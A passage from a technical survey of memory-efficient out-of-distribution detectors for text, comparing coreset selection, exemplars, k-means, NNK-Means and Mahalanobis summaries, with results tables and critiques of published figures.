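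Both methods kept 5% of the patches in the main comparison. At the threshold that catches 95% of defective electrodes, the detector wrongly rejected 54.3% of good ones with density-aware selection and 60.4% with ordinary greedy selection. With 10% of the patches, these rates fell to 53.6% and 58.7%. Ordinary selection had its lowest rate, 56.6%, with 20% of the patches, but scoring an electrode then took 23.4 milliseconds instead of 13.1.

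These gains are uncertain. The standard deviation across ten random splits was about four to six percentage points, and AUROC rose only from 86.5% to 86.7%. The 54.3% is also the best result from eight values of λ, and the other seven gave 54.4% to 58.2%. With X-ray images alone, density-aware selection did slightly worse than the ordinary method.

Chae and colleagues had less success with a method that favoured dense regions. They abandoned it because it kept too little variety and failed on products whose normal images vary a lot. The two results are compatible, because battery electrodes look nearly identical and those products do not. A bank's customers ask about dozens of topics, so their questions are probably more like the varied products. Favouring dense regions would keep more questions about lost cards and fewer about exchange rates.

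Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Coreset Selection via K-Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, also favour dense regions, but to choose training data for classifiers. Their method links each example to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps the example with the most links to it, giving closer links more weight. It then rules out the examples that link to the one it kept, and repeats. Unlike an older method, it doesn't store the distances between all pairs of examples. For 15,000 questions, those distances would take up 900 MB, about 20 times as much as the embeddings.

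With 1% of the training data, classifiers trained on the chosen examples were clearly more accurate than those trained on a random sample. This result does not show that the same choice would help an OOD detector. An isolated example may add little to a classifier's average accuracy, but it may be the only one that keeps a detector from flagging a rare question.

### Fixing the examples before training

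A small subset can represent the data better if the encoder learns to place other examples close to it. Mannix and Bondell (2023), in *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, do this with images in a method called MoLAR:

1. Run all training images through a pretrained encoder, which stays unchanged throughout.
2. Group the embeddings into as many clusters as there are images to keep, and choose the real image nearest to each cluster's centre. These images are the exemplars.
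3. Train a small network on top of the encoder. It classifies each image by its similarity to the exemplars, so training moves images towards exemplars of their own class.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the nearest exemplar.

The classifier already compares each image with the exemplars, so the OOD score takes almost no extra computation. However, this version of the method needs a class label for every training image.

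Mannix and Bondell compared exemplars with the full training set, using *k* = 1 in both cases. The table gives AUROC in per cent for near and far OOD images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet-200 has 200 of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Images stored | Encoder alone, near / far | MoLAR, near / far | Search time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.8 / 98.1 | 95.4 / 99.1 | 0.15 ms |
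| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 93.9 / 94.7 | 94.4 / 98.0 | 0.0002 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 89.9 / 92.2 | 94.9 / 97.4 | 0.15 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 88.3 / 89.2 | 95.5 / 97.1 | 0.001 ms |
| ImageNet-200 | 258,951 | 86.3 / 93.1 | 90.7 / 96.7 | 0.75 ms |
| ImageNet-200 | 600 | 87.1 / 96.4 | 91.4 / 96.7 | 0.002 ms |

With MoLAR, the exemplars did about as well as the full set on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and about one point worse on CIFAR-10. Without the extra training, they scored 1.6 to 3.4 points lower than the full set on the two CIFAR datasets but 0.8 and 3.3 points higher on ImageNet-200. A detector with *k* = 1 can therefore work well with under 1% of its examples, at least on images and when those examples are carefully chosen.

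Mannix and Bondell also trained MoLAR with random exemplars, taking the same number from each class. On CIFAR-10, with four exemplars per class, the AUROC for near-OOD images was 89.6% with random exemplars and 94.4% with chosen ones. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100 with 400 exemplars in total, where random exemplars gave 94.3% and chosen ones 95.5%. The exemplars affect training as well as scoring, so these results do not show how much the choice would matter for a detector with a fixed encoder.

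Exemplars can miss whole classes even when they are chosen deliberately. From a dataset of food photographs with 101 classes, Mannix and Bondell chose 202 exemplars in each of 20 runs. Only a quarter of the runs included every class. A similar method that prefers dense regions never included them all. Mannix and Bondell warn that classes with few examples are especially likely to be missed, and suggest choosing exemplars from each class separately if labels are available.

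### The baseline any compression should beat

A random sample takes almost no work to create, and on ImageNet, a random 1% of the images did almost as well as all of them. A compression method that matches the full kNN detector with 1% of the storage may therefore be no better than random deletion. A fair test would compare the method with a random sample of equal size, even if the method replaces the examples with averages or other learned vectors.

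A method should be compared with a random sample of examples that takes up the same number of bytes. A method that stores 500 vectors should be compared with 500 random examples, and one that stores a 768 × 768 matrix with 768 examples, which take up the same space. If the aim is speed, the random sample should be as large as the time limit allows, using the same search software and hardware.

When a selection method is compared with a random sample, the random sample needs a suitable *k* and its own threshold, since a *k* chosen for the full set would unfairly disadvantage it. Results from several random samples would show how much the error varies by chance. The comparison should also include the false-alarm rate for the topic where it is highest, because a good selection method may have the same average error as the random sample but leave out fewer rare topics.

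The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that carefully chosen examples can work better than a random sample. Random samples should be weakest when the number of kept examples is close to the number of topics. If we keep 150 examples for the 150 intents in CLINC150, a careful choice could cover dozens of intents that a random sample would miss. With 3,000 examples, a random sample would almost certainly cover every intent, so a more careful choice would have less room to improve on it.

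## Cluster centres and soft clustering

A random sample leaves out most of the bank's questions. Clustering also produces a small set of vectors, but it computes each one from many questions, so every question affects what the detector stores.

### K-means as a detector

The k-means algorithm reduces *N* embeddings to *M* centres. It starts with *M* rough guesses and repeats two steps until the centres stop moving:

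1. Assign each embedding to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.

The detector then keeps only the centres, and a new input's OOD score is its distance to the nearest one.

With two centres for the bank's four questions, k-means groups questions 1 and 2 around (0.70, 0.70) and questions 3 and 4 around (0.14, 0.98). The card question scores 0.03 and the tomato question 1.30. A kNN detector with *k* = 1 scores them 0.12 and 1.20, so the centres separate the two messages slightly better here than the stored questions do.

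Averaging can help in real data too, because it cancels out the peculiarities of individual questions. Suppose the bank has many questions on one topic, all with embeddings of length one, and the dot product of any two is 0.5. Each question is then 1.00 away from every other but 0.71 away from their average. An unrelated message, whose dot product with all of them is 0, is 1.41 away from each question and 1.22 away from the average. Measuring distance to the average instead of to a stored question therefore raises the ratio of the unrelated message's distance to that of a message on the topic from 1.4 to 1.7.

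Replacing CLINC150's 15,000 embeddings with 2,000 centres reduces storage from 46 MB to 6.1 MB, and the multiplications per search from 11.5 million to 1.5 million. Product quantization needs only 2.2 MB and still represents every example. Finding the centres takes little computation. One pass of k-means compares every embedding with every centre, which takes about as much arithmetic as encoding 27 short messages.

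Legitimate messages at the edge of a cluster can be far from its centre. Suppose a customer asks about a lost card and a failed top-up in one message, whose embedding is (1, 2), or (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length one. The nearest stored question is 0.18 away, but the nearest centre is 0.32 away. Gulati and colleagues point out that k-means may therefore wrongly flag ID texts at the edge of a cluster.

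K-means also favours large topics, because its objective is to minimise the total squared distance. Suppose the bank can add one more centre. Its 1,000 lost-card questions share a centre, at an average squared distance of 0.05. A second centre would lower that average to 0.04, reducing the total by 10. Its 15 exchange-rate questions lie 0.6 from the nearest centre, so giving them their own would reduce the total by at most 15 × 0.6² = 5.4. The extra centre therefore reduces the total more if it goes to the lost-card questions, which leaves the exchange-rate questions still scoring about 0.6.

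Some newer detectors use k-means only to choose the initial positions of their centres. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), for example, describes one with centres at several layers of a network.

### Describing a message with several atoms

Soft clustering lets a message belong to several clusters at once. Shekkizhar and Ortega (2021) proposed one such method, in *NNK-Means* (NNK stands for non-negative kernel regression), for summarising large datasets. Gulati and colleagues, including Shekkizhar and Ortega, adapted it to detect OOD text.

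NNK-Means stores a set of vectors, called atoms, that together form a dictionary. To score a message, it finds the *k* nearest atoms and mixes them, using weights of zero or more, to match the message's embedding as closely as possible. The OOD score measures how much of the embedding this mixture fails to reproduce.

The two k-means centres from the bank example can serve as atoms A and B. For easy comparison, the last column gives the distance between each message and its best mixture:

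| Message | Embedding | Distance to nearest centre | Weight of A | Weight of B | Distance to best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | (0.72, 0.69) | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Lost card and failed top-up | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Tomato plants | (0.80, −0.60) | 1.30 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.99 |

With a strict threshold of 0.3, the k-means detector would flag the message about two problems and NNK-Means would accept it. Both would flag the tomato question.

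The tomato question shows why the weights must not be negative. If they could be, 1.48 times A minus 1.67 times B would give exactly (0.80, −0.60), and the message would get a perfect score. Two atoms can produce any point in a plane if negative weights are allowed, but only points in directions between their own if they are not.

A few atoms can reproduce far less in 768 dimensions. Mixtures of ten atoms vary in at most ten directions, so most unfamiliar messages still have a large reconstruction error.

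An atom gets weight only if it adds something that the others do not. Take two atoms of equal length with cosine similarity κ, and let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the message's similarity to each. Both get weight only if

κ < *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> < 1/κ.

*GraphNNK* (2026), which uses the same regression to classify graphs, calls this condition the kernel ratio interval. For A and B, κ is 0.80, so the regression uses both only if the ratio of the input's similarity to A to its similarity to B lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The lost-card question is 1.27 times as similar to A as to B, so the regression uses only A. The message about two problems is equally similar to both, so the regression uses both.

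This flexibility could make a detector too lenient, because an unsupported question that lies between A and B would also get a score of 0. After fine-tuning, OOD texts can end up in the gaps between class clusters, so a method that accepts points between atoms might accept some of these texts.

### Learning the atoms and computing the score

NNK-Means alternates between two steps, much like k-means. It first finds the best weights for every training example, using the current atoms. It then keeps the weights fixed and finds the atoms that minimise the total squared error. If *X* contains the examples as columns and *W* the weights, the new atoms are the columns of

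*D* = *X W*<sup>T</sup>(*W W*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>.

If each example uses only one atom, with a weight of one, *W W*<sup>T</sup> is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes. The formula then divides the sum of each cluster's examples by the cluster's size, which is the ordinary k-means update.

To find the weights θ for an embedding *z*, NNK-Means minimises

½ Σ<sub>i,j</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub> *K*(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>j</sub>) − Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub> *K*(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *z*).

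Here *a*<sub>i</sub> are the nearest atoms and *K* is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The simplest choice is the dot product. The first sum discourages putting weight on atoms that resemble each other, and the second favours putting weight on atoms that resemble the message.

This needs little more computation than k-means. If the detector uses the ten nearest atoms, it computes 55 similarities among them, which takes about 42,000 multiplications. Finding those ten among 2,000 atoms takes 1.5 million.

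Gulati and colleagues define the OOD score as the minimum of this expression. As printed, the minimum can never be positive, because setting all weights to zero gives 0. But they report positive scores for individual texts, such as 0.09 and 0.44. Their program presumably adds the missing part of the squared error, ½*K*(*z*, *z*). With unit-length embeddings and the dot product, this term is the same for every input, so it does not change how the inputs rank. Their printed decision rule also flags low scores, which suits a classifier's confidence, but a rule based on an error should flag high ones.

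### Pruning atoms that few examples use

K-means and NNK-Means both need someone to choose *M* in advance. Gulati and colleagues therefore developed an entropy-constrained version, EC-NNK-Means, which starts with many atoms and removes those it rarely uses:

1. Choose the initial atoms with k-means++, a method for picking well-separated starting points, and give each an equal share.
2. Find the weights for every example, with a penalty on atoms that have a small share.
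3. Recompute each atom's share *p*<sub>i</sub>, the number of examples that give it any weight, divided by the total for all atoms.
4. Update the atoms, delete those with a share of zero, and return to step 2.

The penalty shrinks small atoms until some have no examples left. A constant λ sets the penalty's strength. λ is zero for the last two passes and for scoring new inputs, so an atom's size does not directly affect the final OOD score.

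The idea comes from data compression. *Entropy-Constrained Vector Quantization* (Chou, Lookabaugh and Gray, 1989) replaces each vector with the code of a cluster and gives common clusters shorter codes. A cluster with a fraction *p*<sub>i</sub> of the data gets a code of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>i</sub>) bits, so a cluster with 1/8 of the data gets 3 bits and one with 1/1,024 gets 10 bits. The method assigns each vector to the cluster with the lowest sum of error and λ times code length, so a rare cluster has to fit better than a common one to be chosen.

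The formula printed by Gulati and colleagues has the opposite effect. It adds

+ λ Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

to the expression that NNK-Means minimises. The logarithm of a share is negative, and the smaller the share, the more negative it is. For an atom with 10% of the examples it is −2.3, and for one with 0.1% it is −6.9. Putting weight on the rare atom therefore lowers the total more, which rewards rare atoms instead of penalising them.

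The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Gulati and colleagues write that the term penalises rarely selected clusters, and they call it a cross-entropy, which has a minus sign. Their dictionaries also shrink as λ grows, as expected if the term discourages rare atoms. Implementations based on the paper should therefore use a minus sign. STAC-USC, the research group that released the method, has a public repository for it, NNK-Means-OOD.

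With the correct sign, the penalty can work against rare topics. Suppose similarities are at most 1 and λ is 0.1. An exchange-rate question has a similarity of 0.9 to a small atom with 1/3,000 of the total share, and 0.6 to a popular atom with 1/100 of it. The penalty subtracts 0.80 from the first similarity and 0.46 from the second. That leaves 0.10 for the small atom and 0.14 for the popular one, so the popular atom gets more weight even though it fits worse. With λ = 0.03, the small atom would still get more weight, at 0.66 against 0.46.

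Gulati and colleagues tested pruning on 20 Newsgroups with a quarter of the classes as ID data. With λ = 0.1, fewer than 100 atoms remained, and AUROC was about as high as with 2,000 atoms and no penalty, or higher. They report that this uses 97% less memory than kNN, but the reference set has only about 3,800 posts, so the reduction is from 11.6 MB to 0.3 MB. The set also covers only five newsgroups, so there were still up to 20 atoms per newsgroup on average. They did not report a similar test on CLINC150, where 100 atoms would be fewer than the number of intents.

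### Detection results without labels

In their main comparison, Gulati and colleagues used the fine-tuned encoder and the four datasets described earlier. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the detectors that do not themselves use labels. The percentage given with each dataset except CLINC150 is the share of its classes used as ID data.

| ID data | kNN | k-means | NNK-Means | EC-NNK-Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
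| 20 Newsgroups, 25% | 84.67 | 85.17 | 85.54 | 85.27 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 50% | 78.83 | 78.93 | 79.00 | 78.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 75% | 82.28 | 83.19 | 82.23 | 81.86 |
| Banking77, 25% | 94.10 | 94.10 | 94.32 | 94.27 |
| Banking77, 50% | 95.03 | 95.03 | 95.21 | 95.20 |
| Banking77, 75% | 88.84 | 88.60 | 88.48 | 88.52 |
| CLINC150 | 97.89 | 97.88 | 98.22 | 98.22 |
| AG News, 50% | 83.75 | 83.54 | 83.91 | 84.07 |
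| AG News, 75% | 93.09 | 93.49 | 93.22 | 93.43 |

One of the two NNK-Means versions is best in six of the nine rows, k-means in two and kNN in one, but the differences are tiny. Averaged over all nine rows, kNN scores 88.7%, k-means 88.9%, NNK-Means 88.9% and EC-NNK-Means 88.8%. Using cluster centres instead of the full reference set therefore doesn't lower the average score, but with these embeddings soft clustering barely improves on k-means.

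The advantage of NNK-Means on CLINC150 looks larger at a fixed threshold. FPR95 was 10.90% for kNN, 10.72% for k-means and 8.48% for NNK-Means, so NNK-Means made about a fifth fewer false positives than either. On Banking77 with 75% of the intents, the case most like the bank's, its FPR95 was 50.05%, worse than kNN's 45.88%.

It is unclear which errors these percentages measure. Gulati and colleagues write that OOD is the positive class, which would make FPR95 the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Their precision-recall results don't fit that definition. Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the positive class's share of the test data. When a quarter of the newsgroups are ID, about 75% of the test posts are OOD, so random guessing would give an area of about 75% if OOD were the positive class. They report only 55% for kNN, which makes sense only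 if ID was the positive class for this measure. If they calculated FPR95 the same way, it is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID.

The small differences are also less certain than they look in the table. Gulati and colleagues averaged results over five random seeds, but kNN and the classifier-based detectors have a standard deviation of 0.00. This would be practically impossible if each seed had used a newly fine-tuned encoder or different ID classes. The reported variation therefore seems to reflect only randomness in the clustering, and a new fine-tuning run could change the ranking.

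Tuning may have favoured the clustering methods slightly. Gulati and colleagues chose the number of atoms by AUROC on validation data that included OOD examples from the held-out classes, while kNN always used *k* = 1. Uppaal and colleagues found *k* = 1 best for text, so fixing *k* may not have hurt kNN much. The bank has no such OOD examples, so it would have to guess *M* and λ or choose them by how well the atoms reproduce held-out questions.

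### Where soft clustering helps

Soft clustering made a clearer difference when Gulati and colleagues changed the embeddings. On 20 Newsgroups, they tested the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning and an encoder with contrastive fine-tuning. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Embeddings and share of ID classes | kNN | k-means | NNK-Means | EC-NNK-Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 25% | 71.75 | 70.35 | 75.52 | 75.01 |
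| Pretrained, 50% | 69.11 | 68.59 | 72.49 | 70.42 |
| Pretrained, 75% | 67.63 | 67.43 | 69.52 | 67.82 |
| Contrastive, 25% | 79.95 | 80.32 | 80.27 | 80.15 |
| Contrastive, 50% | 77.50 | 78.21 | 77.70 | 77.60 |
| Contrastive, 75% | 78.82 | 80.07 | 79.10 | 79.01 |

With pretrained embeddings, NNK-Means outperformed kNN by 1.9 to 3.8 points and k-means by 2.1 to 5.2 points. K-means and NNK-Means used the same number of atoms, so the gain over k-means must come from how NNK-Means learns and combines them. With contrastive embeddings, k-means performed best of the four methods in all three settings.

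The likely reason is how tightly the embeddings cluster. Contrastive training packs each class tightly, so a single centre describes a text well, and mixing atoms mostly adds the risk of accepting texts in the gaps between them. Pretrained embeddings of the posts do not form separate class clusters, so a mixture of several atoms can fit them better than one centre.

The abstract claims gains of "up to 4 AUROC points on four benchmarks", but the gain of nearly four points over kNN comes from pretrained embeddings on 20 Newsgroups. With the fine-tuned embeddings used in the main comparison, NNK-Means without labels never beat kNN by more than 0.9 points.

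This is still useful for someone who has only unlabelled texts and so cannot fine-tune a classifier. But even 75.52% is well below the 84.67% that plain kNN reaches after fine-tuning in the same setting. If labels are available, training the encoder on them helps far more than choosing a better detector.

### How much storage the atoms save

On CLINC150, NNK-Means stored 2,000 atoms instead of 15,000 queries, which saves 87%. The saving varied a lot between datasets, because Gulati and colleagues chose the number of atoms for accuracy. The table shows their choices for the fine-tuned embeddings and the resulting savings compared with kNN:

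| ID data | Examples | NNK-Means atoms | Saving | K-means centres | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 25% | 3,800 | 2,000 | 47% | 1,000 | 73% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 50% | 7,500 | 2,000 | 73% | 500 | 93% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 75% | 11,300 | 4,000 | 65% | 500 | 96% |
| Banking77, 25% | 2,250 | 1,000 | 56% | 2,000 | 11% |
| Banking77, 50% | 4,500 | 2,000 | 56% | 4,000 | 11% |
| Banking77, 75% | 6,750 | 4,000 | 41% | 1,000 | 85% |
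| CLINC150 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 87% | 2,000 | 87% |
| AG News, 50% | 56,400 | 4,000 | 93% | 4,000 | 93% |
| AG News, 75% | 84,600 | 4,000 | 95% | 500 | 99% |

In two of the three Banking77 settings, k-means had nearly as many centres as there were questions, so its results there provide little evidence about compression. In the third, NNK-Means kept more than one atom for every two questions.

In Gulati and colleagues' settings, k-means used fewer centres than NNK-Means in five of the nine cases, the same number in two and more in two. This does not support their argument that soft clustering needs fewer clusters. AUROC may hardly change with *M*, in which case the choice between 500 and 4,000 is partly chance. EC-NNK-Means would test small dictionaries better, but the main comparison gives only its initial number of atoms, 500 to 4,000, not how many remained.

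None of the comparisons includes a random sample as large as the dictionary. A random sample of 2,000 queries from CLINC150 would contain about 13 per intent and might do nearly as well as all 15,000. The results therefore show that 2,000 vectors are enough, but not that the vectors have to be learned.

The largest dictionary in the table is 12.3 MB. For the company with 1,000 banks, using 2,000 atoms per bank would reduce storage from 46 GB to 6.1 GB, or about 3 GB at half precision. When a bank adds 300 questions about swallowed cards, the company can cluster those separately and append a few dozen new atoms. Rebuilding the dictionary from scratch would require the old embeddings or texts, so the company should keep a copy on disk.

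### How much time they save

Scoring the 5,500 CLINC150 test texts took 7.01 seconds with kNN and about 0.6 seconds with NNK-Means. The next table gives the time in seconds for whole test sets, excluding the encoder's time. The class-wise version uses a separate dictionary for each class.

| Dataset | k-means | NNK-Means | EC-NNK-Means | Class-wise NNK-Means | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
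| 20 Newsgroups | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| Banking77 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 16.68 | 0.37 |
| CLINC150 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 85.67 | 0.64 |
| AG News | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 2.18 | 0.02 |

K-means alone gives most of the speedup over kNN. On CLINC150, it was about 10 times as fast as kNN, and NNK-Means was about 12 times as fast. K-means and NNK-Means both used 2,000 atoms, and NNK-Means has more to calculate for each text, so its small lead must come from the implementation.

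Implementation probably also explains part of NNK-Means's speed advantage over kNN, since on two datasets the speed-up was larger than the reduction in vectors. On CLINC150, NNK-Means compares each text with 7.5 times fewer vectors than kNN but was 12 times as fast. On Banking77, it had about half as many vectors on average and was nearly four times as fast. On AG News, the speed-up was smaller than the reduction, with about 18 times fewer vectors making it 13 times as fast.

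For the bank, with its 10,000 messages a day, the improvement would save only about 12 seconds of graphics-card time daily.

The class-wise version was over 12 times slower than kNN on CLINC150. The program processes the 150 dictionaries one after another. A single dictionary takes 0.60 seconds, so 150 would take 90 seconds, close to the measured 85.67. The same calculation gives 17 seconds for Banking77, which has about 38 ID classes on average, and 2.3 seconds for 20 Newsgroups, which has ten ID classes.

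These dictionaries are much smaller than the single one, with only 25 atoms each on CLINC150, yet each takes almost as long to use. Most of the 0.60 seconds must therefore be overhead that does not depend on the number of atoms. Processing all the classes in parallel could probably avoid most of the delay. Pruning more atoms would save hardly any time at this scale, which fits the nearly identical times of NNK-Means and EC-NNK-Means on CLINC150.

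### Using labels

A class-wise detector scores an input against each class's dictionary and takes the lowest error. It can't mix atoms from different classes, so it should be stricter about texts that lie between classes. The table compares the class-wise versions with two other detectors that use labels, again by AUROC in per cent with fine-tuned embeddings.

| ID data | Energy | Mahalanobis | Class-wise k-means | Class-wise NNK-Means | Class-wise EC-NNK-Means |
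|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 25% | 82.37 | 80.34 | 85.25 | 85.50 | 85.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 50% | 75.86 | 71.33 | 78.96 | 79.23 | 79.20 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 75% | 83.94 | 75.92 | 82.99 | 83.06 | 83.21 |
| Banking77, 25% | 88.75 | 93.86 | 94.05 | 94.27 | 94.29 |
| Banking77, 50% | 92.56 | 95.47 | 95.00 | 95.14 | 95.22 |
| Banking77, 75% | 83.73 | 87.38 | 88.57 | 88.86 | 88.93 |
| CLINC150 | 97.07 | 97.81 | 97.89 | 97.99 | 98.06 |
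| AG News, 50% | 79.90 | 83.42 | 83.72 | 83.26 | 86.30 |
| AG News, 75% | 86.68 | 92.10 | 93.42 | 93.37 | 94.47 |

Using separate dictionaries instead of a single one changed AUROC by at most about 1.4 points on the first three datasets, and made NNK-Means slightly worse on CLINC150. Energy, which takes practically no extra time or storage, was the best detector on 20 Newsgroups with 75% of the classes, and Mahalanobis was the best on Banking77 with 50%. However, Mahalanobis reached only 58% to 63% on the pretrained embeddings of 20 Newsgroups.

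On AG News, with two of the four classes as ID data, the class-wise EC-NNK-Means detector replaced about 56,400 news items with at most 100 atoms, 50 per class before any pruning. This reduced storage from 173 MB to 0.3 MB and raised AUROC from kNN's 83.75% to 86.30%.

It is unclear why this version did so well. Without the entropy constraint, class-wise NNK-Means scored slightly below kNN in the same setting, despite having 350 atoms per class. FPR95 improved only from 46.47% to 45.87%. Gulati and colleagues give no standard deviations for AG News, so the gain could partly come from a favourable run or choice of classes.

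### What a high error means

On Banking77 with 75% of the intents, the median reconstruction error was also higher for questions that the classifier got wrong (0.149) than for those it got right (0.025). If the bank's detector flags a legitimate question, the classifier may well have misclassified it anyway, so the false alarm does less harm than the error rate suggests.

A post's score can still be far from what we would expect from its label. The post in the medical newsgroup that offered amplifier boards for sale was labelled OOD but had an error of 0.20. A post seeking used beekeeping equipment in the classified advertisements group, which was ID, had an error of 0.44. No threshold can classify both correctly, and storing more atoms would help only if some of them represented unusual advertisements.

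### Follow-up work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the NNK-Means results on OOD detection. *GraphNNK* extends the underlying regression to graph classification but does not test it as a detector. Gulati and colleagues note that all their datasets are in English. They suggest using the method on extremely large datasets and pretraining corpora, but their largest reference set had about 85,000 news items, which a kNN detector can store in 260 MB.

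## Gaussian summaries

A Gaussian summary stores where the familiar texts lie, as cluster centres do, and also how much the texts vary in each direction. Its size doesn't depend on the number of examples in the bank. The Mahalanobis detector from the earlier comparisons uses this kind of summary.

### Fitting and scoring

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the usual form of the detector. It needs a class label for every example. Fitting has three steps:

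1. Average the embeddings of each class *c* to get its mean, *μ*<sub>c</sub>.
2. Subtract from each embedding *z*<sub>i</sub> the mean *μ*<sub>c(i)</sub> of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences: *S* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*z*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*<sub>c(i)</sub>)(*z*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*<sub>c(i)</sub>)<sup>T</sup>.
3. Invert *S*.

The OOD score of a new embedding *z* is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

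*s*(*z*) = min<sub>c</sub> (*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> *S*<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>).

If the bank's questions 1 and 2 belong to one intent and questions 3 and 4 to another, the class means are (0.70, 0.70) and (0.14, 0.98). Around these means, the questions vary most along the direction (2, −1), with a variance of 0.018, and least along (1, 2), with a variance of 0.002. A message 0.1 from its class mean scores 0.1²/0.018 = 0.56 if it deviates in the first direction and 0.1²/0.002 = 5 in the second. The card question scores 0.04, and the tomato question scores 650.

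Someone without labels can treat all the examples as one class, as Hofmann and colleagues did for their summarisation and translation models.

### What remains after fitting

The Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues needs the training examples only while it computes the means and the matrix. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the reason for computing these is to avoid keeping all the training features. Gulati and colleagues write that distance-based detectors, including the one by Lee and colleagues, "require storing the entire ID training set", which is true of kNN but not of the Mahalanobis detector.

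After fitting, the detector stores *C* means of *d* numbers each and a *d* × *d* matrix. For CLINC150, that is 150 × 768 + 768² = 705,024 numbers, or 2.8 MB. By comparison, the full reference set takes 46 MB and a dictionary of 2,000 atoms takes 6.1 MB. If each of the company's 1,000 banks had 150 intents, their summaries would take 2.8 GB instead of 46 GB.

The summary always takes as much space as *C* + *d* stored examples, which is 918 for CLINC150. A bank with fewer questions than that would save space by keeping them all. For a bank with more, the fair comparison is between the summary and a random sample of 918 questions.

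The bank can also add an intent without the old embeddings. Lee and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the new class and update the shared covariance matrix, giving the new covariance a weight of 1/(*C* + 1), where *C* is the number of existing classes. With 150 existing intents, the covariance for questions about swallowed cards would get a weight of 1/151, even if there were only a few such questions. If the bank also stores the number of examples it has used, it can weight by example count instead.

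### Scoring time depends on the program

The detector can factor the inverse matrix into *S*<sup>−1</sup> = *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* and store the transformed means *Wμ*<sub>c</sub>. It then multiplies each new embedding by *W* once and measures Euclidean distances to these means. For CLINC150, this takes *d*² + *Cd* multiplications, or 0.7 million, compared with 11.5 million for kNN and 1.5 million for 2,000 atoms.

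A program that multiplies by the matrix again for every class needs *Cd*², or 88 million multiplications, almost eight times as many as kNN. This may explain why Sun and colleagues found the Mahalanobis detector slower than kNN on images. They measured 35.83 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph with the Mahalanobis detector, 10.31 with kNN and about 7 with neither. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions, multiplying by the matrix only once takes about 6 million multiplications in total, so the detector should add almost no time. Multiplying again for every class takes 4.2 billion, more than the 2.6 billion for kNN. Another possible cause is an optional step by Lee and colleagues that changes each image slightly before scoring it, which requires additional passes through the network.

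### Where the cost returns

The matrix grows with the square of the embedding size. At *d* = 4,096, it takes up 67 MB, and a detector that used all 32 layers of a model would need 2.1 GB for its matrices.

For CLINC150, a separate matrix for each of the 150 classes would take 354 MB in total, far more than the reference set the matrices replace. Sharing one matrix also makes the estimate more stable, because it uses examples from all classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this stability as the reason for sharing the matrix.

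Computing the matrix for CLINC150 takes about 9 billion multiplications, as many as running the encoder on ten short messages. Having enough examples is the harder requirement. A fitted matrix partly reflects the accidents of its own examples, so new ID inputs look farther away than those examples did. For Gaussian data, the average squared distance is larger for new inputs by a factor of about

*N* / (*N* − *d* − 1).

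This is 1.05 for the 15,000 queries of CLINC150, but 1.52 for the 2,250 questions in a quarter of the Banking77 intents. The bank therefore has to set its threshold with held-out questions. If it used the questions used for fitting, it would reject far more legitimate messages than it intended.

With too few examples, the detector also can't separate ID from OOD data. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated Gaussian data with 2,000 dimensions. With 2,000 examples in total, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing, while the local outlier factor's stayed above 80%. With 20,000 examples, the Mahalanobis detector did almost as well as the local outlier factor.

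If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. For example, sixty examples vary in fewer than 60 directions, and the detector would have to divide by a variance of zero in all the others. Programs can use a pseudoinverse instead, but it ignores those directions, so the detector cannot detect anything unusual in them.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) showed how much this matters on text in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each of the 12 intents in ROSTD, a dataset of requests to an assistant. With a covariance matrix computed from the same 60 examples, the detector's AUROC was 85.0%. With the same encoder and a matrix computed from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, although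 the embeddings have 768 dimensions. Fine-tuned text embeddings probably vary in far fewer directions, unlike the simulated data, which vary equally in all 768.

### Cheaper and safer matrices

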